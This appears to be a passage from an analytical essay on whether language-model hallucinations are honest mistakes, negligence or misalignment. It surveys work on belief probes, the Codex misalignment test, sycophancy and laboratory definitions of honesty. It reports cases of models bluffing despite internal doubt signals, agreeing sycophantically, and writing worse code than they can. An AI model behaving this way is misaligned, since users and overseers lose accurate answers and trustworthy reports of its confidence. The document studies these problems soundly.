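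Evans and colleagues leave belief out of their definition of an AI lie because it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 had beliefs. They call a false statement a lie if it was strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Hallucinations fit this definition poorly, because training puts some pressure towards truth even if it rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue it may. A guess earns the reward only when it is right.

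They propose instead that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could have recognised this. Negligence depends on what information the system had and what current AI can do, but not on why the system made the statement. A confident answer would probably be negligent if the same model gave it a low P(True). A confident error that no current system could have recognised would not be negligent, though the same error might count as negligent as the technology improves.

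They prefer this standard to a rule requiring honesty partly because beliefs are hard to check. An honesty rule could also reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods, since the system could then state them sincerely.

The philosophers Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) reply in *Honesty and Its Limits* that these problems come from defining honesty too narrowly. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Speakers therefore should not say things without adequate evidence. They also should not say something if they have reason to think the listener, knowing the evidence and the stakes, would not rely on it. By this measure, a confident guess about a drug dose is more dishonest than an equally confident guess about a film's release date. Honest mistakes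 remain possible, but a negligent falsehood is dishonest even if the speaker believes it.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, propose replacing both "lying" and "hallucination" with "bullshit", a term they borrow from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt, as quoted in the Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues call any text produced without regard for truth "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a response to the paper, reads it as claiming that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit and possibly hard. Bullshit need not be false, so the label would also cover a model's correct answers.

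The argument rests on the premise that these programs "cannot themselves be concerned with truth". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) rejects a similar argument, that a language model cannot know anything because all it does is predict text. A system's goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and in the process they came to track the truth. A model trained to predict text could do the same, and the separation of true from false statements in hidden states is some evidence that models do. "Soft bullshit" may still describe particular answers, such as a birthday that a model invents despite having a usable signal that it doesn't know the date.

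### When an internal state counts as a belief

If dishonesty means contradicting a belief, a signal in a model's hidden states is relevant to whether a hallucination is dishonest only if the signal is a belief or something close to one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether a representation is a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

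**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. True beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well, and a representation that is usually wrong could not explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining rather than with quantum computing. Probes meet this standard on simple facts. But hallucinations are common on obscure facts, where a probe's failure may show only that the model has no belief to find. Accuracy is also not enough to show that a probe has found beliefs about truth, because it could be tracking another property that often accompanies truth.

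**Coherence** means that the representation respects logic and meaning. A model that believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve "Paris is not in France", and it should judge "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The evidence is mixed. Probes handle negation in the later layers of newer models but failed to in Llama 2 7B, and they do worse on statements in unfamiliar wording. Coherence alone also cannot identify a belief, as the failures of contrast-consistent search showed.

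**Uniformity** means that researchers can read the representation the same way for every subject. Current probes only partly meet this standard because they transfer well between kinds of simple statement but poorly between tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly because it makes a representation useful to researchers. A model could track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. Researchers could also count a scattered representation as uniform if they had a rule for where to look, such as deeper layers for more complex statements.

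**Use** means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to write, as a person relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, it was using that representation. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that a model uses such a representation when it labels statements that researchers supply. The evidence is much weaker for answers the model writes itself. Gemma's evaluation of its answer affects the confidence it later reports, but researchers found no effect on the answer.

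The standard of use makes it harder to claim that models knowingly state falsehoods. A liar uses knowledge of the truth to choose what to say instead, and Llama seems to do something like this when told to lie. If a hallucinating model carries a signal that its answer is false but the signal plays no part in producing the answer, the signal does not meet the standard in that case. The model could have used this information, but the evidence does not justify calling it a belief that the model contradicted.

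Evans and colleagues' view of belief is slightly more favorable to the claim. They expect a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict a system's competent behaviour and correspond to the computations behind it. These beliefs need not explain what the system does when it malfunctions on some inputs. Gemma reliably answers "pentahedron" under a neutral prompt, so it is reasonable to say that it believes that answer. When it answers "pentagon" under another prompt, it contradicts that belief, but perhaps only as a slip of the tongue would.

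### A test that does not require belief

The developers of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, faced a similar problem when they asked whether it was misaligned. The usual definition of alignment depends on what a model intends, and they could not say whether Codex intended anything. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) therefore proposes a test based on what a model can do. Under this test, a model is misaligned if it can output A and can tell whether the user wants A or B, but outputs B when the user would prefer A.

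Here, a model counts as "capable" of a task if researchers can get it to do the task through better prompts, fine-tuning on a relatively small amount of data, or changes to its internals. These methods must draw out an existing ability rather than add a new one.

To apply the test, the researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, sometimes preceded by three solved examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code despite the bugs helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, because it could write better code and could presumably learn to recognise such an instruction. They acknowledged that the strange prompts might have confused the model, leaving it unable to write better code in that situation, but thought this unlikely because Codex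 had learned from public code that is full of similar bugs.

The snowballing experiment by Simhi and colleagues has almost the same design, but uses wrongly answered trivia questions instead of buggy programs. We can sort hallucinations by applying the test to three cases.

If a model answers a question correctly six times out of six under a neutral prompt, it is capable of the right answer. A wrong answer to the same question is then misaligned, as long as the model can tell that the user wants the truth. This is clearest when the prompt asks for factual answers, and less clear when it tells a story about a weak student, because a wrong answer may then be a reasonable continuation. The test also doesn't specify how reliably the model must answer correctly to count as capable. If one success in 30 rewordings is enough, most of the errors that Kim and colleagues collected count as misaligned,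 but far fewer do if the model must succeed nearly every time.

The Volvo case is harder to classify because Gemma never gave the right answer itself. A model may be able to rank an answer that someone else supplies without being able to produce it.

When a model detects only that it does not know the answer, the user would prefer "I don't know" or a guess with a warning. The models Kim and colleagues tested sometimes answered "I don't know" when invited to, so they were capable of it without further training. But a model must also be able to abstain on the right questions, and some of the models Moon tested often abstained on questions they could have answered. If a model can abstain selectively but invents an answer anyway, that answer is misaligned, even though the model did not know the truth.

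A model may have no signal that its answer is false. When Llama made associated errors, training it to refuse barely separated them from correct answers. If no prompt gets the right answer from the model either, it cannot do anything the user would prefer, so Chen and colleagues' test gives no grounds for calling the error misaligned. This verdict is provisional, because the test gives only sufficient conditions for misalignment. Failing to meet them does not prove that a model is aligned, and a better technique might reveal an ability that current ones miss.

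The test identifies misalignment, which is not the same as dishonesty. Under the test, a lie, a bluff and a lapse of memory all count as misalignment if the model could have done better. This makes the test easier to apply than a test of belief, but it cannot show that a model was trying to mislead anyone.

### The analogy with sycophancy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that hallucination belongs with misaligned behaviour. It uses a mathematical model to argue that hallucination is "formally isomorphic" to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In both cases, it argues, a language model optimises for something that resembles what its trainers want. A sycophantic model optimises for agreement instead of honesty, and a hallucinating one for fluency instead of accuracy.

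In their model, a learner chooses between a fluent falsehood and a truthful answer that may be less fluent or may express uncertainty. The process that rewards it approves the falsehood with probability *p*(F) and the truthful answer with probability *p*(T). The learner does not know these numbers, and it makes a mistaken assumption about them. It assumes that if falsehoods earn approval with probability *θ*, truthful answers must earn it with probability 1 − *θ*. If it gives falsehoods a share *s* of the time, the value of *θ* that best fits its experience is

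*θ* = *s* · *p*(F) + (1 − *s*) · (1 − *p*(T))

It prefers falsehoods when *θ* is above 0.5 and truthful answers when *θ* is below 0.5.

Suppose that truthful answers earn approval 80% of the time and fluent falsehoods 60%. Always telling the truth would then earn the most approval. But a learner that starts out giving only falsehoods gets approval 60% of the time, infers that truthful answers would get it only 40% of the time, and never tries one. With these numbers, a learner stays stuck whenever more than 75% of its answers are falsehoods. A learner that starts out truthful stays truthful. To guarantee truthfulness from any starting point, the trainers must not only approve truthful answers more often than falsehoods, but also approve truthful answers more than half the time and falsehoods less than half the time.

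This is a useful account of how hallucination could survive training that favors truth on balance. However, Xu and colleagues get the result by relabeling the quantities in their model of sycophancy, and they call it a conceptual generalization, not a new theorem. The two failures have the same structure because the researchers assume that the learner confuses fluency with accuracy just as it confuses agreement with honesty. They also assume that a truthful answer is always available, which is plausible if "I'm not sure" counts as one, but not if the language model is confident and wrong.

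The analogy also does not show that hallucinations are lies. In the mathematical model, *θ* represents what the learner expects will be approved, and the learner has no belief about whether its answer is true. Sycophancy often gives better grounds for suspecting dishonesty, because the language model may have given the right answer before the user objected, whereas a language model that invents a fact it never learned has no earlier answer to abandon.

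### Honest mistakes and tools without honesty

Other researchers treat much of hallucination as a limit on what models know. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty, and notes that tests which check only whether an answer is correct cannot distinguish them. Yona and colleagues classify confident errors as capability failures. But they consider expressing uncertainty a form of honesty, so in their view a model that is unsure of a birthday but states it without qualification misrepresents its own uncertainty. This brings their position closer to that of researchers who see an honesty problem. The two sides disagree mainly about how many hallucinations involve a signal that the model could have reported.

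A third group objects to using the word at all. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on an alarm clock, but if it fails they feel frustrated, not betrayed. On their account, honesty concerns trust, so it applies only to something that can appropriately be treated as a person. They take no position on whether an AI system could qualify, but they argue that developers must be consistent. They criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI" that is meant to be safe both because it lacks agency and because it is honest. They argue that a system without agency can only be reliable or unreliable, like a calculator.

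One response is to define honesty by behaviour alone. Şenol and colleagues define epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification for them, and they measure it without claiming to know what a model believes. They ask questions that the model should not be able to answer and sort its replies into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged correct answers and unhedged wrong ones. One score is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, and another is the share that avoid an unhedged falsehood. If a model abstains on 40 of 100 questions, hedges on 10, and gives 20 right and 30 wrong answers without hedging, it scores 0.5 on the first and 0.7 on the second. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they cannot distinguish a bluff from an honest mistake, because a model that believed all 30 of its wrong answers would get the same scores as one that had made them up.

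### How laboratories classify hallucination

AI companies have defined honesty both broadly and narrowly. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made honesty one of three goals for an AI assistant, along with helpfulness and harmlessness. They wrote that an honest AI should give accurate information, be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and be honest about what it knows. Imitating a humble expert's replies, they added, is not enough. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) interprets this definition as close to truthfulness and the absence of hallucination.

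That reading fits the demand for accuracy, but the appendix to the 2021 paper sets a looser standard. It describes an honest assistant as one that always tries to convey accurate information and avoid deceiving people, and an assistant can try to do this and still be wrong. Askell and colleagues also point out that even a perfectly aligned agent can act against someone's wishes because of a mistaken belief. A sincere hallucination would then fall short of the accuracy they want from an honest AI without being a sign of misalignment.

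Anthropic's more recent statement of principles, *Claude's Constitution*, calls honesty "a core aspect of our vision for Claude's ethical character". Nejati-Mehr and colleagues quote this line and observe that the company is willing to discuss Claude as if it were a person. That willingness at least makes it consistent for Anthropic to apply the concept of honesty to its models.

In its system card for o1, OpenAI counted intentional hallucinations as deception, and counted wrong answers to factual questions towards a separate hallucination rate, regardless of what the model might have known. This division is practical because it relies on evidence the company can inspect, but it puts a model that bluffs without writing that it is bluffing in the same category as one that is sincerely mistaken.

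### What the classification changes

If a model hallucinates because it lacks a fact, the natural remedy is to supply that fact through better training data or a search engine. If the model instead had a signal of doubt and did not report it, more facts will give it fewer occasions to bluff but will not stop it from bluffing when it is still unsure. *Representation Engineering* similarly argues that greater capability need not make a model's statements more truthful unless the model is also honest.

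Yona and colleagues point out that when a model is trained to report its uncertainty, the right response depends on what the model knows at the time, but a set of training examples is fixed. An example that teaches a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has learned trains it to misreport its knowledge, so the examples would have to change as the model does. A model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, and appear honest even though its hedges don't depend on its confidence. To check for this, developers would need to test whether changing the model's internal confidence signal changes the hedge.

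Another objection, a commercial one, is that users may prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a warning can be specific, for example by flagging one doubtful date in a long answer. They accept that constant hedging would be useless, because it wouldn't show users which answers to doubt.

The two remedies depend on each other once a model can search. A model that cannot tell when it is unsure will look up facts it could have recalled correctly or fail to look up those it couldn't. A model also needs to gauge its own confidence to decide what to do when a document contradicts what it has learned.

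How a falsehood is classified also affects who is responsible for it. Under Evans and colleagues' proposed standard, a developer could be at fault for a negligent falsehood even if nobody could show that the system had beliefs. If the system had good reason to rely on a source that turned out to be wrong, the falsehood would not be negligent and no penalty would be appropriate. A regulator would need to know what the system could have recognised, which calibration tests and probes can help establish, but would not have to decide whether it lied.
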